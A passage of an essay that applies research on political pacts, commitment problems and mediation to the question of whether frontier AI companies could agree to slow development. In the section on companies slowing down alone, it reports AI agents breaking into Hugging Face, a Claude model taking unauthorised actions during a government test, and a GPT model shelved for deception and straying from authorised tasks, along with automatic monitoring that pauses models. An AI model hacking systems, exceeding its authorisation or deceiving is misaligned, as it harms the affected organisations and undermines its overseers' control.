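A board can dismiss a chief executive suddenly, as OpenAI's did with Altman in November 2023 before taking him back within days. Rivals therefore can't rely much on a promise that rests on one executive's word, because a successor might not keep it. But party leaders come and go as well, and Suárez resigned less than four years after Moncloa. The study of 45 attempts suggests that organisations that outlast their leaders make better partners than dictators who rule alone, and a large company is such an organisation. The risk of replacement should matter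 much less if the board has adopted the promise and would hold the next chief executive to it. Executives can also make concessions at less personal risk, since they face dismissal, while some dictators feared prison or exile.

Staff can leave for a rival and take what they know with them. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the staff of Inflection, eight months after Inflection made safety commitments at the White House. If one company slows down, its most ambitious researchers may move to a company that has not signed the agreement. This makes a limit harder to keep, although it is also harder to hide a breach when people change jobs and stay in touch with old colleagues.

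The result about trade unions suggests that employees might be able to help hold companies to a deal. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* are the nearest thing to a union across the frontier companies, but a shared statement does not give them a seat in negotiations or a way to call a strike. A strike at one company would help its competitors, whereas a general strike puts pressure on the government. To have a similar effect, employees would have to stop work at several companies at once and be willing to lose a great deal of money.

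The technology that the companies would be limiting changes every few months. The wage limit at Moncloa was a percentage, which meant much the same in December 1978 as in January. A limit on AI might cap the computing power that a company uses to train a model, but the cap would restrict companies less each time someone found a way to reach the same result with less computing power. The companies would have to keep revising their agreement, and could fall out over each revision.

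McFaul notes that rivals are less likely to agree about things they cannot divide or later undo. Time is easy to divide, since companies can delay a model by a month or a year. But *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The first company to do it might gain a lead that no later bargain could reverse. Of all the differences between companies and parties, this one probably hinders agreement most.

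Most of the people who would sign an AI agreement have never had reason to fear violence from one another. They have nothing like Spain's memory of the Civil War to push them towards compromise, so they may be slower to reach a first agreement. That agreement could be easier to keep, because no signatory commands an army that might reject it and there are no killings to avenge. But pacts were valuable partly because they protected people from being jailed or killed, and companies don't need that protection from one another. In the evidence on power-sharing, guaranteed seats help mainly after a civil war, so some guarantees in political pacts may be worth less to a company.

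### Arms control and self-regulation

The AI debate also draws on two other models, arms control and industry self-regulation.

Arms control is a fitting model for the rivalry between the United States and China, because neither can appeal to a higher authority or simply take the other's word. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem by limiting things that inspectors could count, such as missiles. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation between countries to explore how far the two governments could verify that each is keeping its AI commitments. It argues that such verification could widen the range of risks on which they can cooperate.

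Pacts are a weaker guide than arms control treaties to checking compliance. Spain's opposition did not need inspectors to find out whether the government had legalised a union or freed a newspaper from censorship, but a company can train a model without its rivals noticing. Research on pacts does, however, draw attention to divisions within each side, which are easy to overlook in arms control treaties. Such divisions could matter just as much in an AI company if its researchers want to slow down and its investors do not.

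In industry self-regulation, companies in the same business set rules for themselves. They often do this after an accident at one company has damaged the reputation of all, as chemical companies did after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, or to keep the government from writing stricter rules. This model includes customers and investors, who hardly appear in studies of pacts. It also accounts for companies that benefit from the industry's reputation while neglecting their own safety. The White House accord, with its auditors and board committees, is closer to self-regulation than to a pact or a treaty.

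But the rules in such schemes usually raise everyone's costs without deciding who wins. A limit on the speed of AI development could decide who wins, so pacts are the better guide here. Spain's Communists gave up their demand for a republic and then did badly at the polls, but they remained a legal party with seats in parliament. A company that agreed to slow down would want to know what it could still count on if it came third.

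## Why signatories break their word when power shifts

A company in third place could count on an agreement only if the leading company still had a reason to keep it, and by then the leader might gain more by breaking it. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. A deal that all sides prefer fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and cannot credibly promise not to. This can happen even when everyone is honest, because leaders may sincerely intend to keep an agreement when they sign it and still see, as clearly as their opponents do, that they will want something different in two years.

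### The commitment problem

The idea comes mostly from the study of war. War destroys lives and wealth, so some settlement would nearly always leave both sides better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments sometimes fail to reach one. Sometimes they bluff about their strength and misjudge each other. But even governments that understand each other perfectly may fail to settle, because no higher authority will enforce an agreement.

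Suppose one country is growing stronger than its neighbour. It would gladly promise to keep its future demands modest if the neighbour agreed not to attack now. But once it is stronger, it can demand more, and the neighbour will have to give way. The neighbour sees this coming and may prefer to fight while it still has a fair chance, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In Fearon's account, it fears the terms a stronger rival could later impose without a war. He gives the example of Russia before the First World War, whose leaders might have liked to promise Austria that they would not push too hard in the Balkans. Everyone could see that a stronger Russia would push anyway, so the promise was not worth proposing.

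Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides save by not fighting (the bargaining surplus).

Suppose two countries share a yearly income, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it. Each has an even chance of winning today, so the declining country can expect 40 per cent of the income a year from fighting now (half of the remaining 80 per cent). If its rival's chance of winning will rise to 80 per cent next year, the rival could then expect 64 per cent from a war and will settle for no less. That leaves at most 36 per cent for the declining country, which does better to fight at once. The rival could offer it the whole income for the first year, but that would not make up for the smaller share in all the years that follow. If the rival's chance rose only to 70 per cent, the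 declining country could still get 44 per cent in peace, and it would wait. With these numbers, it fights if the rival's chance will rise by more than 25 percentage points. In general, patient countries fight if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the chance of winning and d is the share of income that war destroys.

Powell points out that models of coups, civil wars and democratic transitions have the same structure, so the argument should carry over to pacts. In a pact, the equivalent of striking first is throwing the other side out of government, and for an AI company it would be starting to race again.

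### A repeated game between two developers

The usual answer to such worries is that the parties will deal with each other again. A company that cheats this year loses its rivals' cooperation next year, and the prospect of that loss may be enough to deter it. Such an agreement is self-enforcing, meaning that the parties keep it because they gain more by keeping it than by breaking it.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, notes that for repeated play to sustain cooperation, the players must be patient, the game must go on indefinitely, and everyone must be able to see what the others do. He argues that AI development does not meet these conditions. Fearon adds a more basic limit, which is that a betrayal may leave no next round in which to punish it. He gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot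 the other in the back.

A small model shows how much this limit matters. In each period two developers choose whether to pace or to race, and their payoffs have the same order as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with a bigger prize for racing alone:

| | The other paces | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| A developer that paces gets | 3 | 0 |
| A developer that races gets | 5 | 1 |

Both developers value the future somewhat less than the present. A payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 today if it comes in the next period, 0.81 if it comes in the period after that, and so on. A payoff of 1 in every period, starting now, is therefore worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Pacing together forever is worth 30 to each developer.

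Now suppose that one of them cheats, and the other finds out after one period and stops pacing for good. By then the cheater has won a permanent lead with probability p. The lead is worth 5 a period, or 50 in all. If it fails to win the lead, both race for good and get 1 a period, or 10 in all. Cheating is worth

5 + 0.9 × [50p + 10(1 − p)] = 14 + 36p.

Pacing holds as long as this is no more than 30, which means that p can be at most 16/36, or about 0.44.

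If the other developer needs three periods to find out, the cheater collects 5 three times, worth 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 = 13.55. Whatever follows is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 of its face value:

13.55 + 0.729 × [50p + 10(1 − p)] = 20.84 + 29.16p.

Now p can be at most 9.16/29.16, or about 0.31. If cheating stays hidden for seven periods, a signatory does better by cheating than by complying, even with no chance of a lasting lead.

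More patience helps only a little. If cheating is discovered after one period, the limit on p rises from 0.44 towards 0.5 as the developers come to value the future as much as the present. Once a cheater is more likely than not to win for good, the two developers won't keep the agreement, however much they value the future.

The model uses invented payoffs and has no third developer that could overtake both companies while they pace. Neither company can mistake an honest rival for a cheater or pace a little less than it promised. Two real companies would probably negotiate again soon after an agreement collapsed, which would make the punishment milder and cheating more tempting. The model also leaves out outside payments for compliance and fines for cheating, either of which could change the calculation.

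The most important omission is the risk of disaster. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at every kind of mental work) is bad even for the likely winner, because it makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely and coming first may not bring the dominance that racers hope for. The paper is mainly about countries, but the argument applies to companies too. If these drawbacks reduce the value of racing alone from 5 to 4, the limit on p rises from 0.44 to 0.63. If they reduce it to 3, cheating is never worthwhile, however likely it is to succeed. People who disagree about whether AI companies could keep a pact may actually disagree about how much a company would gain from being alone in front.

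### Why Poland's rulers accepted a shift and Sudan's did not

In the spring of 1989 Poland's Communist government held Round Table talks with Solidarity, the trade union it had banned. Their deal reserved 65 per cent of the lower house, or 299 of 460 seats, for the ruling coalition. Solidarity could compete for the other 161 seats and for a new Senate. In June it won all 161 and 99 of the 100 Senate seats.

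The ruling coalition still had its majority, but the Communist party held only 173 of the coalition's seats. The rest belonged to smaller parties that had obeyed it for forty years. In August the two largest of these, with 103 seats between them, sided with Solidarity. That gave Solidarity 264 votes, and one of its advisers, Tadeusz Mazowiecki, became the first non-Communist prime minister in the Soviet bloc. The guarantee covered the coalition as a whole, so it no longer protected the Communists once their partners could leave.

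The government still had the army it had used to crush Solidarity in December 1981, but this time it gave up power peacefully. Force was less useful than before, because martial law had not rescued the economy and Mikhail Gorbachev's Soviet Union was no longer willing to send tanks to keep Communist governments in power. Losing had also become easier to accept. In July, enough Solidarity members of parliament had stayed away or spoiled their ballots for General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who had imposed martial law, to narrowly win the presidency. Mazowiecki then left the defence and interior ministries in Communist hands. These concessions were very similar to what Fearon describes when he notes that a rising state can have good reason to limit its own new strength, since doing so may save it from attack.

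The Communists also failed to see the shift coming. They had expected to do much better in June, so they never faced a deadline for acting.

Sudan's generals did face such a date. In April 2019, after months of protests, the army removed the dictator Omar al-Bashir, and in August the generals and the civilian opposition agreed to share power for 39 months. A general would chair the governing council for the first 21 months and a civilian for the remaining 18. A later peace agreement with rebel groups restarted the 39-month period, and the two sides disagreed about the exact date of the handover. By the autumn of 2021, though, many people expected it within weeks. On 25 October the chairman, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, dissolved the council and detained the civilian prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok.

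The generals had a lot to lose. Civilian politicians wanted to send Bashir to the International Criminal Court, establish who was responsible for killing more than a hundred protesters in Khartoum in June 2019, and bring the army's many businesses under government control. Some civilians might have been willing to treat the generals leniently, but in 2019 they could not bind whoever would hold the chair in 2022, and the army could still prevent the handover. This is close to what Powell describes, where a side that is temporarily strong uses its strength while it can.

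Poland and Sudan differed in how much the losers stood to suffer, what force could achieve, and whether anyone knew when power would shift. We can't tell from two cases which difference mattered most. If Moscow had offered to send troops in August 1989, Poland's Communists might have refused to accept defeat. The coup in Sudan also had causes outside the agreement, including a bitter split among the civilians. It turned out badly for nearly everyone, and in 2023 the army went to war with the paramilitary force that had helped it seize power.

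Even so, a known end date is dangerous regardless of these details. Suppose the two developers in the game know that their pact will end in the tenth period. In that period neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both will race. Knowing this, they also have nothing to lose by racing in the ninth period, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first. Real leaders seldom reason that far back, and Burhan broke his agreement only a few weeks before the known date.

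### How quickly a lead in AI could grow

Many people in the AI industry think a company's lead will at some point become permanent, though no company can say when. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the length of task AI models can reliably complete was doubling about every four months, up from an earlier pace of every seven months. At that rate, if a company stood still for six weeks, its rival's models could handle tasks about 27 per cent longer than its own. If both companies then progressed at the same rate, it would stay six weeks behind, which would be annoying but survivable.

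Recursive self-improvement would change this, because the leader's better models would speed up its own research and widen its lead in both time and capability. If the leader's doubling time fell to one month, a six-week pause would leave the other company behind by a factor of 2.6.

How close this is remains uncertain. On a standard test of making AI training code run faster, Claude achieved a speedup of about threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they got about four times as much done with AI as they would have without it, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. But people still chose the problems, and human review of all the new code had become a bottleneck. Anthropic wrote that full self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. Research also needs computing power, which even a clever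 model cannot create on its own.

Companies' belief that a breakthrough is possible may be enough to weaken a pact, long before anyone makes one. Suppose each period carries a one-in-ten chance that a discovery ends the agreement and leaves both developers racing permanently. The value of pacing falls from 30 to about 20.5, because the developers can no longer count on a long future together. Pacing then holds only if p is at most about 0.18.

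Anthropic wrote that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", since a developer that continues while others pause could take the lead. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the same problem between states, and argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence. Companies cannot go to war, so the likely result is that none of them signs a pause agreement, or that one signs and keeps training.

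### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Anthropic is the best-documented case of an AI company revising a promise under competitive pressure. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while the others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

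Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has an extremely capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It will then hold back until its own safeguards are as good. It also promises a serious effort to copy any competitor's better safeguard that costs about the same, but doesn't commit to delaying while it does so. The July 2026 version of its policy still contains these commitments.

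The list omits the middle case, a close race with at least one careless competitor, in which Anthropic promises no delay. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in that situation and, by the company's own account, might do the least good.

The old policy was less absolute than many people thought. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points to an escape clause in a footnote. In its later wording, the clause said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to relax them if others did not follow, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do so too, or if it is clearly ahead.

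Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave further reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. People generally took the old policy to require security that could keep out government-backed hackers by then. He saw no way to achieve this in time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down almost as much. He added that the old rule rewarded the wrong behaviour, because staff who admitted that a model had crossed a threshold would bring heavy burdens on the company.

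Karnofsky also rejected the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry. He wrote that if one company paused alone, some companies not far behind the leaders would see an opportunity rather than a warning. In the game above, both developers prefer pacing together to racing together. If Karnofsky is right, some real developers do not share that preference, so no threat to resume racing would make them cooperate.

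The critics mostly objected to the broken promise rather than to the reasoning. In the replies to Karnofsky, Oliver Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Another commenter was astonished that people could discuss the change at such length without mentioning how much money the decision-makers stood to make. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked Anthropic for admitting the change in advance but argued that it had made coordination harder, both with Anthropic and between other companies and governments. He expected that almost anything would be excused on the grounds that somebody else was behaving worse.

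Williams and Freund were hostile at first but became fairly sympathetic, because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred an honest policy to one that Anthropic would not follow. They still worried that others would copy the retreat without the new risk reports Anthropic introduced with it.

Karnofsky seems right that people relied on the old promise more than they should have. It was a commitment problem inside a single company. If pausing would have handed the lead to a rival, Anthropic would have gained by breaking its word, and nobody could have stopped it. But the critics are right that Anthropic lost credibility by giving up its best-known promise before the promise had required a single pause, and any company asked to sign a pact with it will remember that.

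### Companies that slowed down alone

Within months, companies were slowing down anyway. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute. Both companies used the time to tighten their controls. OpenAI's new system alerts staff to worrying activity within 30 minutes and pauses the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert within that time.

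In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it had been more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

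Anthropic's latest delay is different because it came before training rather than after an accident. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of work on its next model, from November to January. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the delay will last at least six weeks and is meant to give the company time to improve security. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) adds that Amodei may extend it if he is not satisfied by January.

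These episodes count against the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which no company ever slows down unless the others do. They also count, a little, against the idea that investors will always punish restraint. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, but one day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have concluded that a company able to wait six weeks must be doing well.

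The pauses are weaker evidence of whether a company would keep a costly promise to its rivals. They were short, and each company decided for itself when to start again. OpenAI and Anthropic also had selfish reasons to stop, since a model that deceives its users is a bad product and an agent that breaks into other companies' computers can get its developer sued. A pact would have to hold even when the danger falls mostly on other people and the model is otherwise ready to sell.

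Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. The repeated game also requires predictability, because a rival that learns about a pause only after it has ended cannot respond with a pause of its own.

### What might keep the agreement together

One remedy is to move in small steps and wait for the other side after each one. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory, and every concession makes the side that receives it a little stronger. The two never fight as long as small concessions bring only small changes in power, even though the weaker state could fight early, before it has given too much away. They may fight if the next piece of land includes something like a mountain pass, which would make its owner much harder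 to beat. Powell finds that if war destroys a fixed share of what is at stake, only a fairly large jump in power is sure to cause one.

For AI companies, a small step might be to postpone a training run by two weeks once a rival has visibly done the same. The summer pauses suggest that companies can tolerate delays of this size. A company whose rival cheated would lose two weeks, but it could stop cooperating and could probably still catch up. Unlike a large promise about the distant future, each completed exchange would also give both companies some evidence about the other.

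Small steps work while a two-week advantage is worth about two weeks of progress. Automated AI research could make that advantage worth much more, so small steps may stop working just when pacing matters most. This is a strong reason to start early. It also suggests making the steps smaller and the checks more frequent as the companies get closer to automating research, although they will find it hard to agree on how close they are.

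Conditional promises address a different fear, that of being the only one to stop. A company that says "we will slow down if you do" risks little if the others race, so rivals have more reason to believe it than they would an unconditional promise. In June Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. But every company can make such a promise and then wait for the others. Anthropic's February policy also requires strong evidence about all competitors with comparable models, so one competitor that refuses, or merely keeps its safeguards secret, releases Anthropic from the promise.

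Companies could reduce both problems by naming the rivals that must take part and setting a common start date. Anthropic acknowledges that a credible pause also needs rules for what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Even a well-drafted condition leaves the temptation to cheat in secret, which depends on p and on how soon the others would notice.

The most ambitious remedy is to agree on limits before anyone knows who will lead. A company that might come first or third has reason to accept rules that protect whoever comes third, just as Spain's parties did before their first elections. The leading companies still seem uncertain enough about the outcome for this to work, but that may soon change. It may also help if the company in the lead makes the proposal, since, as Karnofsky remarks, the leader in a race is the most credible party to offer a draw.

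Agreeing on a limit early makes it easier to sign but not, by itself, easier to keep. Once a company knows it is ahead, it faces the same temptation as Russia in Fearon's example. So the agreement would have to take effect while the companies are still close, and require the eventual winner to give up something it can't easily take back. Fearon mentions that under the old European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains. The equivalent among AI companies might be a standing duty on whoever is ahead to share its safety methods, or to give its rivals access to its most capable model for safety research. Competition law might get in the way, and no company has offered to do this. But a leader that had already shared these things would have a smaller lead to exploit, and its rivals would have less reason to break the agreement first.

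## Mediators, guarantors and what makes them believed

In the game between two developers, each company could rely only on the other. An outsider might help them reach an agreement and make it harder to break, provided both believe what the outsider tells them.

### Three jobs for an outsider

A mediator helps the parties reach a deal by carrying information and proposals between them. A guarantor promises to protect the parties or punish breaches after the deal is signed. An adjudicator settles disputes about what the deal requires and whether somebody has broken it. One government can do all three jobs, and people often call it a mediator throughout, but each job solves a different problem.

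Rohner (2022), in *Mediation, Military and Money*, a survey of research on ending armed conflicts, uses a simple bargaining model to separate the mediator's job from the guarantor's. Suppose the government thinks the rebels have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war, the rebels put their chances at 70 per cent, and the war would cost the two sides 15 per cent of what they are fighting over. No division will satisfy both, because their estimates differ by 20 points and peace would save them only 15. A mediator with better information can narrow that gap. But a side that expects its opponent to break the deal later needs a guarantor, because better information does not solve this commitment problem.

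An adjudicator matters even when everyone is honest. Two companies could intend to keep an agreement and still disagree about whether a long experiment counted as a training run. If nobody can settle the question, the company that feels cheated must either accept the other's conduct or retaliate.

### Kydd's case for biased mediators

Mediators usually try to look neutral, but *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) argues that neutrality can make them useless for one of their most common tasks, warning one side that the other will fight unless it gets a concession.

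He compares two such warnings. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell General Galtieri that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied that it wouldn't. In 1999, during NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo, the Russians told Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. The facts supported both warnings, but Haig openly sympathised with Britain and would have said the same thing if Britain had been bluffing. Russia, as Serbia's friend, had no reason to frighten it needlessly.

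In Kydd's model, one side, the holder, has most of what the other side, the challenger, wants. In his illustration, the holder has 60 per cent of the stake and would win a fight 40 per cent of the time. A fight would cost the holder 30 per cent of the stake. The holder doesn't know what a fight would cost the challenger, which could be anything from nothing to 40 per cent. If that cost is below 20 per cent, the challenger would rather fight than accept its present share. With no other information, the holder does best to raise the challenger's share from 40 to 55 per cent, which leaves a 12.5 per cent chance of a fight.

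Now a mediator arrives with a hint about the challenger's costs that is right 60 per cent of the time. The mediator can't get this hint by asking the challenger, who would claim to be ready for a fight in any case. It has to come from the mediator's own sources, such as spies or long acquaintance. Suppose the hint is that the challenger is probably unwilling to fight, and the holder believes whatever the mediator reports. Kydd's formulas then give these results:

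| What the mediator reports | Share the holder offers | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|
| The truth: the challenger is probably unwilling to fight | 50% | 20% |
| A lie: the challenger is probably willing to fight | 58% | 3% |

A mediator who only wants to avoid a fight will give the warning whichever way the hint points, even if that means lying. The holder therefore learns nothing from the warning and should ignore it, even when it is true.

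A mediator who also wants the holder to do well has a reason to be honest, because it loses something when the holder concedes unnecessarily. If the mediator minds a fight as much as the holder does, it must care at least 78 per cent as much as the holder about the holder's share, or it will be tempted to exaggerate the danger of a fight. Above 138 per cent, it is tempted to hide a real danger so that the holder concedes less. A mediator who minds a fight only a third as much as the holder can be honest while caring 26 per cent as much about the holder's share. So the more a mediator wants an agreement, the more it must favour the holder before anyone should believe it.

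Kydd adds that good mediators of this kind are rare, since people who know the other side well tend to have come to share its views. Haig had worked with the British for years, which made him a good judge of what they would do but also led Argentina to discount what he told it.

The main objection to the model is that it covers a single encounter in which the mediator faces no penalty for lying. A mediator who expects to work again has a reputation to protect. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, build on Kydd's result but describe other ways a mediator can become credible. For example, a democratic government that deceives the parties runs a greater risk than other governments that its own press will find out.

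Another reply is that a neutral mediator may not need any information of its own. Horner, Morelli and Squintani model a mediator that hears from both sides in confidence and reveals only part of what it hears, so neither side gains much by exaggerating its strength. Kydd had already objected that, in earlier models of this type, the mediator must sometimes allow a fight it knows enough to prevent in order to keep the parties honest, and a real mediator who wanted peace would not do that.

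The evidence on bias is mixed. Kydd cites a study of crises between 1918 and 1988 in which Christopher Gelpi found that challengers did worse when they were allied to the mediator. The model predicts this, since a friend is best placed to persuade someone to concede. But Kydd admits that many of these mediators were great powers, which could also have bribed or threatened their allies. Beber (2012) argues in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* that biased mediators are relatively ineffective. He also argues that the outsiders most likely to resolve a dispute seldom choose to mediate, which makes it hard to learn much from those who do.

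AI companies need a different message from the one Haig carried. Google needs to know whether Meta would slow down if Google did, and hardly needs a mediator to tell it that Meta is willing to race. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006) studies messages of this kind and finds that a mediator fails if it is biased towards one side or only wants cooperation. The mediator has to care about the issue, hold a moderate position on it and not stand to lose too much from conflict. Wanting to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for limited bias or indifference. For AI companies, then, Kydd's argument for bias mainly rules out mediators who will vouch for anyone to get a signature.

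### Outside guarantees after civil wars

The best-known evidence on guarantors comes from civil wars. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) examines 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. The two sides held formal talks in 17 of them. An outside power guaranteed the agreement in six of those negotiations, and all six settlements succeeded, which generally meant lasting at least five years. Only two of the other eleven negotiations produced a settlement that lasted.

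Walter's explanation is that peace within one country requires at least one side to give up its army. Governments and rebels often agree on the issues, but whoever disarms first may not survive if the other side cheats. After the ceasefire in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, British and Commonwealth soldiers joined the rebels in their assembly camps. The rebel leader Robert Mugabe later called this "really vital", because it stopped the Rhodesian forces from attacking. The two settlements that lasted without a guarantee, in Colombia and Yemen, also fit this explanation, because the parties there had no regular armies of their own to disband.

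She gives three conditions for a believable guarantee. The guarantor must have its own interest in keeping the promise, be strong enough to punish whichever side cheats, and show its resolve by accepting some loss or risk, for instance by stationing troops where an attack would hit them. In Laos and Vietnam, the outside forces left after the settlement, often on a date announced in advance, and the fighting resumed. A weak guarantee could be enough if the treaty left each side with a good deal of power. Sudan's rebels settled in 1972 with little more than the Ethiopian emperor's promise of safety, but their agreement also had some of the most detailed provisions for self-government of any of the settlements.

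Six out of six is weaker evidence than it looks, because guarantors can choose which agreements to back and may avoid hopeless ones. Walter also counted a very large deployment of troops as a guarantee if it brought peace, which builds success into the definition. One of her successes is Lebanon in 1976, although most historians date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990. Her later book, *Committing to Peace*, covers negotiations up to 1992 and concludes a little more cautiously that talks "almost always" succeeded if an outsider helped to carry out the agreement. Kydd quotes its finding that governments and rebels were 39 per cent more likely to bargain successfully with a mediator. By Walter's figures, mediation helps the parties sign, but a guarantee makes much more difference to whether the peace lasts.

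Civil wars are an imperfect guide to transitions because most transitions don't involve two armies merging into one. Spain's Communists had no troops to disband in 1977, and the Moncloa bargain on wages held without an outside guarantor. AI companies resemble Walter's rebels even less, because a company that slows down keeps its staff, its chips and its ability to speed up again. Walter notes that countries can often cooperate without a guarantor because a country that still has its army can survive being cheated.

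This comparison is reassuring only while a company that slows down can still catch up. Once a rival's lead could become permanent, that company would be almost as vulnerable as a rebel who had disarmed, and it would want a guarantor.

### Deals that weaken over time

An outsider can also push the parties into a deal they would not otherwise have made. In *Agreement without peace?*, Beardsley (2008) studied international crises from 1918 to 2001 and concluded that mediation makes agreement more likely at first but less durable. The mediator's bribes and threats make peace attractive for a while, but then the mediator's attention moves elsewhere, the parties' demands change, and the terms no longer suit them. In *The Mediation Dilemma* (2011), he reports that 34 per cent of mediated crises flared up again, compared with 21 per cent of unmediated ones, and that the benefit of mediation wore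 off after about four and a half years.

Raw figures like these can mislead, because mediators tend to get the hardest cases. Ruhe and Volg (2021), in *Sticks and carrots for peace*, reanalysed the evidence and found instead that heavy-handed mediation went with substantially more stability than no mediation, although the advantage faded and was no longer statistically significant after several years. Mediation without bribes or threats made no apparent difference to stability. Beardsley (2021), in *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, accepted that the lighter forms do less for stability than he had thought but maintained that nearly all his original findings stand.

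They still disagree about whether heavy pressure eventually does harm, but both find that its benefits don't last. Rohner's survey warns that researchers have struggled to show that mediation causes peace at all. A company whose deal depends on a broker's pressure could reasonably ask what will hold the deal together once the pressure stops.

### Tunisia's National Dialogue

Tunisia's pact broke down even though it had excellent mediators. After the dictator Ben Ali fled in January 2011, voters elected an assembly to write a constitution, and the Islamist party Ennahda led the government. In July 2013 gunmen killed Mohamed Brahmi, the second left-wing politician murdered that year. About sixty members walked out of the assembly, and its speaker suspended it. The Egyptian army had overthrown an elected Islamist president three weeks before Brahmi's death, so Ennahda had good reason to fear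 being overthrown too.

Four Tunisian organisations mediated: the trade union federation UGTT, the main employers' association, the Human Rights League and the lawyers' association. They wrote a roadmap under which the government would resign in favour of a non-party cabinet, the assembly would finish the constitution and new elections would follow. Ennahda's prime minister resigned and an independent replaced him, and in January 2014 the assembly adopted the constitution by 200 votes to 12. The four organisations won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2015.

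All four mediators cared about the result. The UGTT had quarrelled with Ennahda and was closer to the opposition. It had called general strikes after both murders in 2013, so it could punish either side for walking out. The employers usually opposed the UGTT, so a proposal that both supported was hard to dismiss as one-sided. As a group, the four were fairly close to the moderate but interested mediator in Kydd's second model.

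The mediators had no comparable role once the elections were over. The constitution provided for a court that could have taken over part of that role, but the parties in parliament never agreed on enough of its judges for it to open. On 25 July 2021 President Kais Saied, a former law professor who had taken no part in the 2013 deal, invoked emergency powers, suspended parliament and dismissed the prime minister. Under the constitution, members of parliament could have asked the court after thirty days whether the emergency still existed, but the court had never opened. A year later Saied replaced the constitution through a referendum in which fewer than a third of voters took part.

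A working constitutional court might not have stopped President Kais Saied from suspending parliament in 2021. He could have ignored a ruling, and many Tunisians, sick of a deadlocked parliament and a failing economy, welcomed what he did. But Tunisia's politicians had seven years to set up the court and had not done so by the time they needed it.

### South Africa and Inkatha's late entry

South Africa appointed an adjudicator, and its main parties reached their central bargain without an outside mediator. The National Party had ruled since 1948 under apartheid, which denied black South Africans the vote in national elections. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk legalised the African National Congress (ANC) and released its leader, Nelson Mandela, after 27 years in prison. Formal talks opened in December 1991, broke down in May 1992 and stopped altogether in June after a massacre in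 the township of Boipatong. That September de Klerk and Mandela agreed to restart them.

In November 1993 South Africa's negotiators approved an interim constitution. It provided for an election open to all adults, then up to five years of shared government in which any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats could claim places in the cabinet. The ANC won 252 seats in April 1994, and Mandela became president with de Klerk as one of his two deputies. The new parliament then wrote a permanent constitution, but it had to respect 34 principles agreed before the election, and a new Constitutional Court would decide whether it did. The white minority therefore had both a promise about what a future majority would do and a body that could hold the majority to it. In September 1996 the court rejected the first draft. Parliament revised it, and the court approved the new version in December.

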